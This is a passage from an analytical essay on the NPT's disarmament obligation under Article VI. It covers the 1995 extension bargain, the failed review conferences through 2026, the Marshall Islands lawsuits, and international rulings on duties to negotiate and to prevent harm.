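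The most obvious concession was a ban on all nuclear test explosions, which non-nuclear states had sought for decades. Disputes over a test ban had helped prevent two of the four earlier review conferences from agreeing on a final document. Negotiations in Geneva were already under way in 1994, so the extension vote did not start them, but several nuclear-weapon states were holding out for loopholes, including permission for small "safety tests" and an easy way to leave the test-ban treaty after ten years. According to *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), a report by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, they withdrew these demands just before the conference opened in April 1995. All five nuclear-weapon states also issued declarations about not using nuclear weapons against states without them, which the UN Security Council noted in a resolution six days before the conference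 opened.

At the conference, South Africa broke the deadlock. It had dismantled its small arsenal and joined the NPT in 1991, and other non-aligned states found it hard to oppose Nelson Mandela's government. Its foreign minister proposed principles to serve as "yardsticks" for judging progress, and about 25 key delegations drafted a text based on the idea. The parties then adopted three decisions without a vote. The first strengthened the review process, the second set out principles and objectives, and the third made the treaty permanent.

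The second decision gave the nuclear powers an unusually definite task, to complete the test-ban treaty no later than 1996. It also called for negotiations to start immediately on ending the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. It returned to open-ended wording on reducing arsenals, calling only for the "determined pursuit" of "systematic and progressive efforts".

Canada had meanwhile collected signatures for indefinite extension from 104 of the 178 parties. Participants in Rotterdam thought that governments would not have honoured those signatures without the concessions. Pressure also played a part, as the White House asked the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela to silence or remove diplomats who were promoting other options. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided, avoided a divisive vote by having the parties agree that a majority for extension existed, rather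 than that they all wanted it.

The five nuclear powers accepted the principles partly because the text contained no timetable for disarmament. They also took care to keep the treaty's extension unconditional. Participants recalled that the final document listed the three decisions on separate lines because a single line might have suggested that the third depended on the first two. Other governments have remembered the deal differently. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, stress that Indonesia, South Africa and many others insisted on an integrated package, and quote a Canadian ambassador who described the goal as "permanence with accountability".

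The negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed it that September. This is the strongest evidence that the disarmament promise ever changed their behaviour. Weeks before they needed other states' votes to extend the NPT, they gave up positions they had defended, and they then met the 1996 deadline. India and Pakistan, both outside the NPT, refused to sign and held nuclear tests in 1998.

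Several facts make the effect look smaller. The talks already had their own momentum. Some nuclear powers had also been trying to ensure that the talks could not end before 1996, as the Acronym Institute noted in a study of the negotiations, so the deadline required them to move little faster than they were already prepared to. China held a nuclear test three days after the conference closed, and France announced in June 1995 that it would resume testing. Both completed their planned series before the treaty opened for signature. The comparison with India and Pakistan is also uneven, because the five nuclear powers had carried out about two thousand tests between them and had much less left to learn. The bargain probably closed the loopholes and made it harder to let the talks drift, but it is much less likely to have produced a test ban that would otherwise never have existed.

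Article VI of the NPT gave the non-nuclear states a grievance and a subject to bargain over, but their bargaining power came from Article X, which set a date by which the nuclear powers had to seek their agreement to extend the treaty.

### After the vote

Once the treaty was permanent, the nuclear powers no longer needed other states to agree to extend it. Dhanapala had favoured a rolling extension of 25 years, which would have brought another decision in about 2020. The non-nuclear states instead got more discussion, through preparatory meetings in each of the three years before a review conference, with a mandate to cover substance as well as procedure.

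The Acronym Institute reported that by 1998 the nuclear-weapon states "seemed to regret having agreed to so much in 1995" and were resisting any mechanism that others could use to press them on disarmament. The 1998 meeting produced almost no agreement except on arrangements for the next one. Participants later recalled in Rotterdam an understanding that none of the commitments on the review process were legally binding.

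The test-ban treaty has not taken full effect. The US Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999, and it still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China, Russia and the United States, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), an editorial by the head of the Arms Control Association. Even so, none of the five nuclear powers has openly held a nuclear test since 1996, although Washington accuses China of a secret one in 2020 and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing. Talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material were supposed to start immediately in 1995, but no such treaty exists.

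Non-nuclear states could still put pressure on the nuclear powers by blocking consensus at review conferences, embarrassing them in public, or threatening to leave the NPT. But most non-nuclear states rely on the treaty to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb, so leaving would hurt them more than it would hurt Washington or Moscow.

### Two attempts to make the promise specific

Since they could no longer bargain over how long the treaty would last, the non-nuclear states tried to make Article VI more specific at the review conferences. The thirteen practical steps of 2000, whose legal status is disputed, included several that outsiders could check. The nuclear powers kept to the step that called for a halt to test explosions. The seventh step called for the United States and Russia to bring the START II treaty into force and preserve their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In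 2002 the United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty, and Russia renounced START II the next day. Another step called for a treaty on bomb material within five years, but the deadline passed without serious negotiations.

The American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking after Washington disowned the list in 2003. Norris and Kristensen's table shows them falling from about 31,600 warheads in 2000 to 22,400 in 2009. The two governments were cutting warheads for their own reasons while abandoning the commitments that would have constrained them.

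The 2010 conference adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 of the points on disarmament. One action committed the United States and Russia to seek the early entry into force of New START, a treaty limiting their deployed long-range weapons. The treaty took effect in February 2011. This was the plan's clearest success but hardly a test of it, because the two countries had signed the treaty the month before the plan was adopted.

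The plan also pressed the five to be more open about their arsenals. On 3 May 2010, the day the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that the American stockpile stood at 5,113 warheads. The timing suggests that the conference influenced the decision, although Washington gave up fairly little by publishing a number and could easily stop doing so. The first Trump administration stopped the disclosures in 2019. The Biden administration restored them, withheld the figures for three years, and released them again in 2024. Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021, and France announced in 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal.

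The nuclear powers also promised in 2010 to move rapidly towards reducing the global stockpile of all types of nuclear weapon. The stock of usable warheads fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017 but has grown every year since, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The world total, including retired weapons, is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they retired earlier. The clearest reversal was Britain's. It had planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260.

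### Three failed conferences

No review conference since 2010 has agreed on a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That dispute went back to 1995, when Arab governments accepted the treaty's extension without a vote in return for a resolution calling for such a zone. In 2022 Russia blocked the draft over passages about Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had seized.

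At the 2026 review conference, the immediate obstacle to agreement was Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text to the parties on the final day, 22 May, so neither government had to block it publicly.

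None of the three conferences collapsed over Article VI, so their failure does not directly show that the nuclear powers had stopped honouring it. The changes to the 2026 draft are more telling. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version dropped the first draft's references to the urgency of disarmament and to a successor to New START, along with its criticism of expanding arsenals. It also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. In 1995, the non-aligned states had feared that extension would create that entitlement.

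Kimball writes that the five nuclear-weapon states together forced out any commitment to begin "negotiations on disarmament". The final draft called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue", which it said "could facilitate future arms control discussions". Article VI already obliges them to pursue negotiations, so the draft was weaker than the treaty on this point. Kimball leads an advocacy group, but *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, gives the same account and calls the draft a significant weakening of earlier commitments.

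The nuclear powers did not win every argument. Most parties insisted on keeping support for the test-ban treaty in the text, over American objections. But a proposal to make the five nuclear powers answer questions about their disarmament reports was much weakened. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account of the last day, Elbahtimy (2026) says earlier drafts required interactive sessions in every review cycle. The final draft required them only in the next cycle and moved them into a "private plenary". By the end, Elbahtimy writes, many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the document passed.

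The conference met less than three months after New START expired in February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the American and Russian arsenals. Both governments had stopped exchanging the treaty's public data on deployed weapons in 2023. SIPRI expects both to deploy more weapons in the coming years, partly because each can load more warheads onto missiles it already has.

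The other three are expanding their arsenals or preparing to. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is expanding faster than any other country, though even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be about a quarter of the American or Russian military stockpile. President Emmanuel Macron said in March that he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal, and Britain intends to increase its stockpile under the higher ceiling it set in 2021. After its long fall, the world total is likely to start rising soon, because new weapons are entering service faster while dismantlement slows.

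### The nuclear powers' defence

In 1995 each of the five nuclear powers told the conference that it had fulfilled its obligations, and four listed the cuts they had made. That was easier to say while warhead numbers were falling. More recently the United States has argued that it cannot disarm further until the world is safer. The Obama administration had made a similar point in 2010, when it called the conditions for giving up nuclear weapons "very demanding", and in 2018 Ford turned the idea into a diplomatic initiative.

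Evans traces the development of a US project originally titled "Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament". In a paper, the United States argued that pursuing numerical cuts without addressing the fears that lead states to keep nuclear weapons would help neither disarmament nor security. It called for dialogue on those fears and for effective deterrents to stay in place throughout the process. Other governments suspected that "conditions" meant new preconditions. Washington denied this, but by early 2019 it had replaced the word with "environment" without changing the content much. More than 40 states, including all five nuclear-weapon states, attended the first working meeting in Washington. The United States described the project as an illustration of its commitment to "effective measures" under Article VI.

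The argument that disarmament depends on better relations deserves some weight. A government that disarms while its rivals add weapons may make war more likely, and the largest cuts did follow an easing of tension. But the nuclear powers help create the conditions in question. The bad environment of 2026 includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's build-up, and American and Israeli attacks on Iran. If poor relations suspend the duty, the parties with the most power over those relations can largely decide when it applies. A working group on the causes of insecurity may also be useful without being a negotiation, which is what Article VI calls for.

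Chatham House offers a counterexample from 1985, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus at the review conference even though arsenals were close to their peak. This shows that rivals can cooperate in bad times. It is weaker evidence about disarmament, because they agreed on a document, and the world's stockpile grew by about 6,000 warheads over the following year.

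Each of the three largest powers also defends itself by blaming another. At the 2026 conference the American delegate said that all five have responsibilities under Article VI and that Washington had proposed talks among them. China's delegate replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest in such talks. Russia pointed to its offer to respect New START's limits for another year, which Washington had not taken up. Kimball considers the American proposal too vague to lead anywhere. China is right that the arsenals are unequal, but Article VI binds China too. The duty to pursue negotiations allows this sort of stand-off, in which each government can point to its own proposal that a rival has declined.

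### The ban treaty

Some non-nuclear states had concluded well before 2026 that review conferences would not produce disarmament. In 2017 they negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In the Brookings collection, Einhorn and Steven Pifer, another former US diplomat, both attribute the treaty to frustration with the lack of progress under the NPT. It took effect in 2021, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks it, describes support as growing.

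Unlike Article VI, the ban treaty has definite central duties, and a state that keeps a single warhead after the deadline for destroying it is in breach. The nuclear-weapon states, which could accept Article VI because it required only effort, strongly oppose the ban treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its strict prohibition therefore applies only to states that have no nuclear weapons.

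## What happened when Article VI was taken to court?

In April 2014, while other non-nuclear states were pressing for a ban treaty, the Marshall Islands filed applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states. It also sued the US government in a federal court in California. The Marshall Islands is a Pacific country and one of the smallest parties to the NPT. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands. The Marshall Islands asked judges to decide whether the nuclear powers had kept their promise to negotiate, and did not seek compensation for the tests.

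The International Court of Justice's 2016 judgment, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, sets out the claims against Britain in full. The Marshall Islands alleged that Britain had failed to pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. It also alleged that Britain was upgrading its nuclear weapons, meant to keep them indefinitely, and had obstructed other states that wanted to start talks. It asked the court to declare Britain in breach and order it to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself. It did not ask the court to make Britain scrap any warheads.

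The phrase about bringing negotiations to a conclusion came from the court's 1996 advisory opinion. Mohammed Bedjaoui, who had presided over that opinion, sat in the new case as the judge the Marshall Islands was entitled to appoint, and John Burroughs was one of its lawyers. But the claim did not depend entirely on their strong reading of Article VI, because if Britain really had opposed every attempt to begin negotiations, it might have broken even a duty only to try.

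### Six states that never consented

The ICJ needed each state's consent to hear a case. Under Article 36(2) of the court's statute, a government can consent in advance by making a standing declaration that accepts suits from other states that have done the same. The Marshall Islands deposited its declaration on 24 April 2013, exactly a year before it sued. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, India and Pakistan had such declarations.

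The Marshall Islands invited the other six (the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea) to accept the court's jurisdiction for this one case. None did, and the court never entered those applications on its list of cases. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, therefore did not have to answer. The claims against India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, rested on customary law, so the case against Britain was the only one that could test Article VI as a treaty duty.

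Britain raised five objections to the case. It argued that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, that exceptions in the two countries' declarations excluded the claim on two separate grounds, that the court could not decide the matter without the other nuclear powers, and that a judgment would have no practical consequence. The court ruled only on the first objection.

### A disagreement that did not count as a dispute

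The court's role under its statute is to decide disputes, so it has no jurisdiction without one. In 1924 its predecessor defined a dispute as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", and later judgments required that one side oppose the other's claim. In October 2016 the majority held that the evidence must also show that, on the day the applicant filed its case, the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant opposed its views. The majority reasoned that a state would otherwise have no chance to respond to a complaint before being sued over it.

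The Marshall Islands relied partly on its own public statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts towards disarmament. The judges took this as encouragement, since asking states to intensify their efforts implies that some are already under way. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands went further, saying that "States possessing nuclear arsenals are failing to fulfil their legal obligations". This was an accusation, but Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the statement did not identify anything that Britain had done wrong.

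The lawyers also pointed to votes at the UN, where the General Assembly had called in December 2013 for urgent negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention. That resolution passed by 137 votes to 28, with the Marshall Islands in favour and Britain against. The judges replied that such resolutions contain many propositions, so a vote on the whole text does not show a government's view of each one. They held that the lawsuit could not create the dispute required for the case to be heard. They also held that Britain's refusal to join disarmament initiatives and its renewal of its weapons could not show opposing legal views, because the Marshall Islands had never complained to Britain about them. The Marshall Islands admitted that the two governments had not discussed the matter directly, although senior British officials had visited the islands before the case began.

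### A tied court

The judges split eight to eight over whether there was a dispute with Britain, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote decided the case. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), Abraham had expressed reservations about the court's recent rulings on disputes at the time, but felt bound to follow those rulings. The court voted nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases.

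All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted in Britain's favour, as did the Japanese and Italian judges. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show whether the six were protecting their governments or shared a cautious view of what judges should decide about national defence.

James Crawford, who had earlier guided the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, made the most thorough criticism in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford*. He wrote that neither the ICJ nor its predecessor had ever rejected a whole case because there was no dispute. The judges had dropped part of a claim for that reason three times, after the two governments had discussed closely related matters. Crawford also argued that the majority had created a new rule by requiring that the respondent knew of the applicant's complaint. Earlier judgments had sometimes noted such knowledge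 but had not required it. The majority relied heavily on one of those judgments, which the court delivered the day after the hearings in the British case ended.

Crawford's other main argument was that some disputes are multilateral. Many states had accused the nuclear powers in shared forums of failing to carry out Article VI, and the Marshall Islands had gradually joined them. In 1962 the court had accepted that governments that had already argued a matter collectively need not each go through "the formality and pretence" of separate talks with the same opponent. Crawford thought the same reasoning applied here. He noted that India and Pakistan had both attended the Nayarit conference, yet the court still found that they had not been aware of a dispute.

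The dissenters have the better argument on precedent. In 2008 the court overlooked a defect in Croatia's case against Serbia because Croatia could have cured it by filing again. The Marshall Islands could have done the same, and after two and a half years of litigation the two governments clearly disagreed. Still, the majority was protecting a real interest, because a government should have some chance to answer an accusation before it becomes a defendant. Even Crawford, who dissented, agreed that filing a case cannot by itself create a dispute.

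The Pakistani case shows another difficulty, specific to promises with a popular goal. Abdulqawi Yusuf (2016), in *Declaration of Vice-President Yusuf*, rejected the awareness test but still found no dispute, because both countries supported disarmament negotiations and had voted for the same UN resolutions. A government that keeps endorsing the goal can therefore make it harder to prove a disagreement about whether it is keeping its promise. In the case against India, which also voted for disarmament while keeping its arsenal, Cançado Trindade, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, however, thought the two countries' contrasting conduct was enough to establish a dispute. His approach suits an open-ended duty better, since parties to such a duty usually disagree about performance and rarely about the goal.

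### Would a letter have been enough?

The court said a state need not send a formal protest or give notice that it intends to sue, but in practice a letter is now the safest way to meet the awareness test. The Marshall Islands could have written to Britain, naming the conduct it objected to and alleging a breach of Article VI. Britain would almost certainly have denied the breach, because ministers had told Parliament in 2006 and 2010 that renewing the country's nuclear weapons was consistent with the NPT.

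The ICJ's later practice supports this. In July 2022 it ruled on Myanmar's objections to a case that The Gambia had brought over the treatment of the Rohingya minority. The Gambia had sent Myanmar a diplomatic note in October 2019 alleging breaches of the Genocide Convention, and sued a month later after receiving no reply. Myanmar argued that a dispute required both sides to be aware of each other's opposing positions. The judges unanimously rejected this objection, reasoning that a state could otherwise prevent any case by staying silent. They inferred Myanmar's opposition partly from its failure to answer and partly from its earlier public rejection of UN investigators' findings. The accusation was much graver than one about disarmament talks, which made Myanmar's silence stronger evidence of opposition, but the Marshall Islands had not taken the simple step of sending such a note.

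A letter giving notice could also prompt a government to change the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, and Britain reserves the right to do so with immediate effect. Judge Peter Tomka warned that requiring notice could therefore deprive the court of jurisdiction before a case was filed.

A letter would not have resolved Britain's other objections either. In *Separate opinion of Judge Tomka*, Tomka accepted that a dispute existed but still concluded that the case could not go ahead. He thought judges could not assess whether one nuclear power was open to a negotiated agreement without hearing from the others that would have to join it. Crawford answered a similar British argument by saying that although no state can negotiate alone, a state can breach a duty to negotiate by its own conduct. His answer is persuasive when a government refuses every invitation to talk, but Tomka's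 worry has more force when a government says it would negotiate if its rivals did.

Judge Hisashi Owada, who voted with the majority, suggested that a new application might overcome the objection, because Britain now knew about the complaint. Britain closed off that possibility within five months. Its new declaration, in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2017), requires six months' written notice of any claim. It also excludes cases about nuclear weapons or disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have accepted the court's jurisdiction and are taking part. All four had declined to do so in 2014.

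In a written statement to Parliament, *International Court of Justice*, the junior foreign minister Sir Alan Duncan (2017) justified the notice rule as a chance for diplomacy and said that Britain's nuclear conduct could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation". The second point resembles Tomka's, but the new condition gives each of the other four powers a veto over any such case against Britain. A smaller change covered repeat cases. The previous declaration (UK Government 2015), published while the case was under way, excluded a "dispute" that was substantially the same as an earlier one, and the new text also excludes a repeated "claim". This is probably because the Marshall Islands could otherwise have argued that its first case had involved no dispute, as the court itself had found.

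India and Pakistan also tightened their terms for accepting the court's jurisdiction. Pakistan's attorney general said that the country had excluded matters of national security for the first time, according to *Pakistan restricted ICJ jurisdiction in March* (The Express Tribune, 2017). India's new declaration (United Nations, 2019) excludes disputes that originated before September 2019. Neither government blames the Marshall Islands in these sources, and their quarrels with each other are at least as likely a reason.

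### The American case

The suit in California did not depend on international consent, but it faced obstacles in American constitutional law. The Marshall Islands asked the court to declare the United States in breach of Article VI and to order it to call and convene disarmament negotiations within a year. A district judge dismissed the case on 3 February 2015, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported. The judge held that the case raised a political question and that an order to the United States alone could not cure the alleged injury, because the other nuclear powers were not before the court.

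The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the dismissal in July 2017. Judge Margaret McKeown (2017) gave the panel's three overlapping reasons in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America*.

The main reason the case failed was that Article VI is not "self-executing". American judges can apply a self-executing treaty clause directly once the country has ratified the treaty. Other clauses bind the United States internationally but leave Congress or the president to carry them out. McKeown found that the promise to "pursue negotiations" was for the president to perform, and that terms such as "effective measures" gave judges no standard to apply. The ratification history supported this reading. In the Senate debate, J. William Fulbright, chair of its foreign relations committee, had reassured a colleague that nobody would be able to enforce the treaty against the United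 States.

McKeown's next reason followed from that finding. A plaintiff in a federal court must show that the court can remedy its injury, and judges cannot remedy the breach of a clause they have no power to enforce. Asking only for a declaration would not have helped, because an American court can issue one only when judges could enforce the right in question.

The last reason was the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some matters to the president and Congress, including whether, when and how to negotiate with foreign powers. McKeown wrote that supervising such talks would make judges "nanny to the executive".

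The Marshall Islands and its supporters answered that American judges regularly decide whether employers and unions have bargained in good faith. McKeown replied that a court would also have to decide which measures were "effective", what counted as "an early date" and what it meant to "pursue" talks among many countries. That reply is stronger against a claim that American proposals were inadequate than against a claim that Washington was refusing to negotiate at all, because a judge could recognise a flat refusal without defining every term in the article. But the order the Marshall Islands wanted would still have directed the president's diplomacy, so a narrower claim would probably have failed too.

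The US government acknowledged that the NPT was binding under international law and that a breach might lead to "international legal remedies". But it had declined to let the ICJ hear the case, so the Marshall Islands had no court that could order such remedies.

### Vague wording or missing jurisdiction

No court has ruled on whether any state has breached Article VI. The cases that followed the 1996 advisory opinion all ended before judges examined the evidence of breach.

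| Where the claims stopped | Cases | Did the wording of Article VI contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | ICJ applications against the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea | No |
| Existence of a dispute | ICJ cases against Britain, India and Pakistan | A little, because the accuser had to specify which conduct was the breach |
| Effect in domestic law | US appeal | Yes, alongside the fact that only the president can negotiate |
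| Remedy | US case, in both courts | Partly, because the duty depends on other states' cooperation |
| Political question | US case, in both courts | Yes, but the president's power over diplomacy mattered more |

If Article VI had instead required each nuclear-weapon state to destroy its last warhead by the end of 2000, the ICJ would still have had no jurisdiction over the six states that refused consent. The case against Britain might have gone ahead, because a general complaint that nuclear-armed states were in breach would have been enough to identify the offending conduct, and a single vote would have changed the result on Britain's objection. In the United States, clearer wording would have removed McKeown's complaint about standards but might not have saved the case, since her opinion quotes a legal scholar's view that courts may be unable to enforce even a precise duty to dismantle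 weapons.

If the drafters had kept the vague article but added a clause letting any party take a dispute about the treaty to the ICJ, all five nuclear-weapon states would have had to answer. A letter to each would have met the awareness test, and with all five in court, Tomka's objection would have been much weaker. The judges would then have had to decide how much effort Article VI requires. That would have been difficult, but international courts have ruled on duties to negotiate before.

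Lack of jurisdiction therefore explains more of the failure than vague wording does, but the two are related. A government that accepts a duty only because it is open-ended is unlikely to let a court decide what the duty requires. Britain was the only nuclear-weapon state that had consented to such a ruling, and it withdrew that consent soon after it won.

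## How do international courts decide that a state has not tried hard enough?

The judges in the Marshall Islands cases never reached the question of how much effort Article VI requires, but earlier rulings would have helped them answer it. Arbitrators and international judges have ruled on duties to negotiate since the 1920s, and on duties to prevent harm for almost as long. In a few cases they have found that a state did too little.

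### The signs of bad faith

The most useful list of signs that a state has not tried hard enough comes from a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux. The lake is on the French side of the Pyrenees, but its water runs into Spain through the river Carol. In 1950 France's state electricity company applied to divert the water into another French river and return it to the Carol through a tunnel, according to InforMEA, a UN-run collection of environmental cases. France at first thought it owed Spain only as much water as people downstream actually needed, but later offered to return all of it. Spain still objected. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) records Spain's argument that an 1866 treaty forbade such works without both countries' prior agreement.

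The arbitrators ruled for France. Requiring Spain's agreement would have given Spain a veto, and they would not read a veto into the treaty without clear wording. They held that France did have to consult Spain and take its interests seriously, and found that it had done so. They also described what would break a duty to negotiate. In the English text of *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)*, examples include breaking off talks without justification, delaying them abnormally, disregarding agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. An outsider can check for all of these without knowing what a government privately intends.

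Refusing to consider any change of position is another sign that a state has not tried hard enough, because the ICJ's 1969 ruling requires talks to be "meaningful". West Germany had held talks with Denmark and the Netherlands in 1965 and 1966 on dividing the North Sea bed. Denmark and the Netherlands believed that the law required a line equally distant from the neighbouring coasts, which would have left West Germany a small share because its coast curves inward. The ICJ (1969) held that no such rule bound West Germany. It also found that the talks had fallen short of the standard, because Denmark and the Netherlands had seen no reason to depart from their rule.

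Nobody had accused the two governments of lying. They sincerely held a mistaken view of the law, and the talks still failed the test, so a government can fall short by being inflexible even when it is honest. Under Article VI, a nuclear power that attended disarmament talks after ruling out any change to its arsenal would fall short in the same way, however sincerely it believed in deterrence. A government that offered to make changes if its rivals did would be much harder to fault.

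In its 1969 judgment, the ICJ did not declare that any state had broken the law. It expected the three governments to negotiate again on the basis of the judgment, and in 1971 they agreed on boundaries that gave West Germany a larger share.

### One accord, two promises

The ICJ gathered these tests together in a case between Greece and the country now called North Macedonia. Greece objected to its neighbour's use of the name "Macedonia", which is also the name of a Greek region. In their 1995 Interim Accord, both states made an open-ended promise to keep negotiating over the name under UN auspices, and Greece made a specific promise not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations. Greece could still object if the country would be called anything there other than its provisional UN name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008, at a summit in Bucharest,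 Greece blocked its neighbour's entry to NATO because the name dispute remained unsettled.

The country sued over the specific promise and won by fifteen votes to one. In *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the ICJ explained that the exception to that promise concerned what an organisation would call the new member, so it did not apply when the applicant called itself "Macedonia". The objection was a single act at a known meeting.

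Greece argued in its defence that its neighbour had already broken the open-ended promise by negotiating in bad faith. It complained of an inflexible stance, continued use of the disputed name, and pressure for a "dual formula" under which a compromise name would apply only in dealings with Greece. The court said it could judge how the two sides had negotiated without taking a view on the name. It set a high standard of proof, taken from a 1925 arbitration between Chile and Peru, which had held that "something more must appear than the failure of particular negotiations". The accusing state needs clear and convincing evidence, which may be circumstantial.

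Greece did not prove that the applicant had breached its duty to negotiate in good faith. Leaders on both sides had made unbending public statements, but the UN mediator had described the negotiations in positive terms in early 2008. The applicant had been willing to put one of the mediator's proposed names to a referendum, but Greece rejected it. Sixteen years without agreement did not prove a breach either, because good faith "cannot be measured by the result obtained".

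That sentence is hard to reconcile with John Burroughs's view that the results of a negotiation matter under international law, as well as how the parties conduct it. In a July 2026 speech, however, Burroughs again treated the NPT as a special case.

The two claims are natural to compare because they came from the same document and went before the same judges. The comparison is imperfect, though, because they concerned different governments' conduct and Greece raised the good-faith claim only to excuse its own breach. North Macedonia may have negotiated honestly, in which case the claim deserved to fail. But proving even a justified accusation would have required years of diplomatic records. The judges also relied heavily on a neutral mediator who had watched the talks, and disarmament negotiations that never start have no such observer.

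The court declared that Greece had broken its promise but declined to order it to stop, reasoning that a court must presume a state will act in good faith after a ruling against it. Despite winning the case, the country joined NATO only in 2020, after it and Greece had agreed on the name North Macedonia.

### Skipped steps and careless conduct

A duty to negotiate is easier to enforce when the treaty also sets out a procedure. A 1975 statute governs the River Uruguay, which Argentina and Uruguay share, and lets either country take a dispute to the ICJ. A country planning works that might affect the river must first inform a joint commission. If the works could do significant harm, the country must also notify its neighbour and negotiate. Either side may go to court if they have not reached agreement within 180 days.

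In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay had issued initial permits for two pulp mills, in October 2003 and February 2005, without giving the two countries' river commission the information it had repeatedly requested. It sent Argentina the environmental studies only afterwards, and it authorised construction before the negotiation period had ended. The court could establish this largely by comparing the dates on the documents.

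Argentina also claimed that Uruguay had failed to take due care to prevent pollution, and lost by eleven votes to three. The judges measured care against outside benchmarks, asking whether the completed mill used the best available technology and whether its discharges exceeded the commission's water-quality standards. They found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, thought the court should have appointed its own experts to examine the science. They had a point, since carelessness is harder to prove when a court leaves technical evidence to the parties.

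Argentina received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. The judges refused to order the mill dismantled, because Uruguay had been free to build once the talks failed in February 2006, and they refused compensation for similar reasons. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the court for drawing an artificial line between procedure and substance that ruled out any compensation. Their complaint is fair as far as deterrence goes, since a government has little reason to talk before building if it can approve the building first and pay nothing. But Argentina could not show that proper talks would have changed where the mill was built.

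### Doing nothing in the face of genocide

The clearest finding that a state had not tried hard enough came in a case Bosnia brought against Serbia under the Genocide Convention, which obliges states to prevent genocide as well as to refrain from it. In July 1995, while the case was pending, Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007 the ICJ held that the massacre was genocide and that Serbia had neither committed it nor been an accomplice, but that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent it.

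The duty to prevent genocide was an obligation of conduct, which required Serbia to use "all means reasonably available", a phrase the ICJ repeated in its 2025 climate opinion. To decide what was reasonable, the judges looked at how much influence Serbia had and what it knew. Serbia had financed and supplied the Bosnian Serb army and had close political ties to its leaders. It knew, or should have known, that there was a serious risk of genocide once Srebrenica fell. The judges found that it had nevertheless done nothing, and they did not accept its claim that it had been powerless.

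The court held that Serbia could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. It reasoned that a state can owe an effort even if that effort would not have worked, and that several states together might have succeeded where one would not. Both reasons matter for duties that no state can carry out alone. A nuclear power that says talks are pointless because its rivals will not join is making a similar excuse, but it has a better case than Serbia did because a negotiation needs a partner, unlike a warning or a threat to cut off supplies.

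Bosnia's claim for compensation failed because of the same uncertainty. The judges held that Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had tried to prevent it. Instead of awarding money, they declared that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. They also ordered Serbia, under its separate and more definite duty to punish genocide, to hand over suspects, including General Ratko Mladić, to the UN tribunal in The Hague. Serbia arrested Mladić in 2011, by which time the European Union had also made his arrest a condition of closer ties.

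| Case | Duty | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Lanoux, 1957 | Consult Spain before diverting water | Kept | None |
| North Sea, 1969 | Negotiate a seabed boundary | Earlier talks fell short | Fresh negotiations |
| Bosnia v. Serbia, 2007 | Try to prevent genocide | Breached | Declaration |
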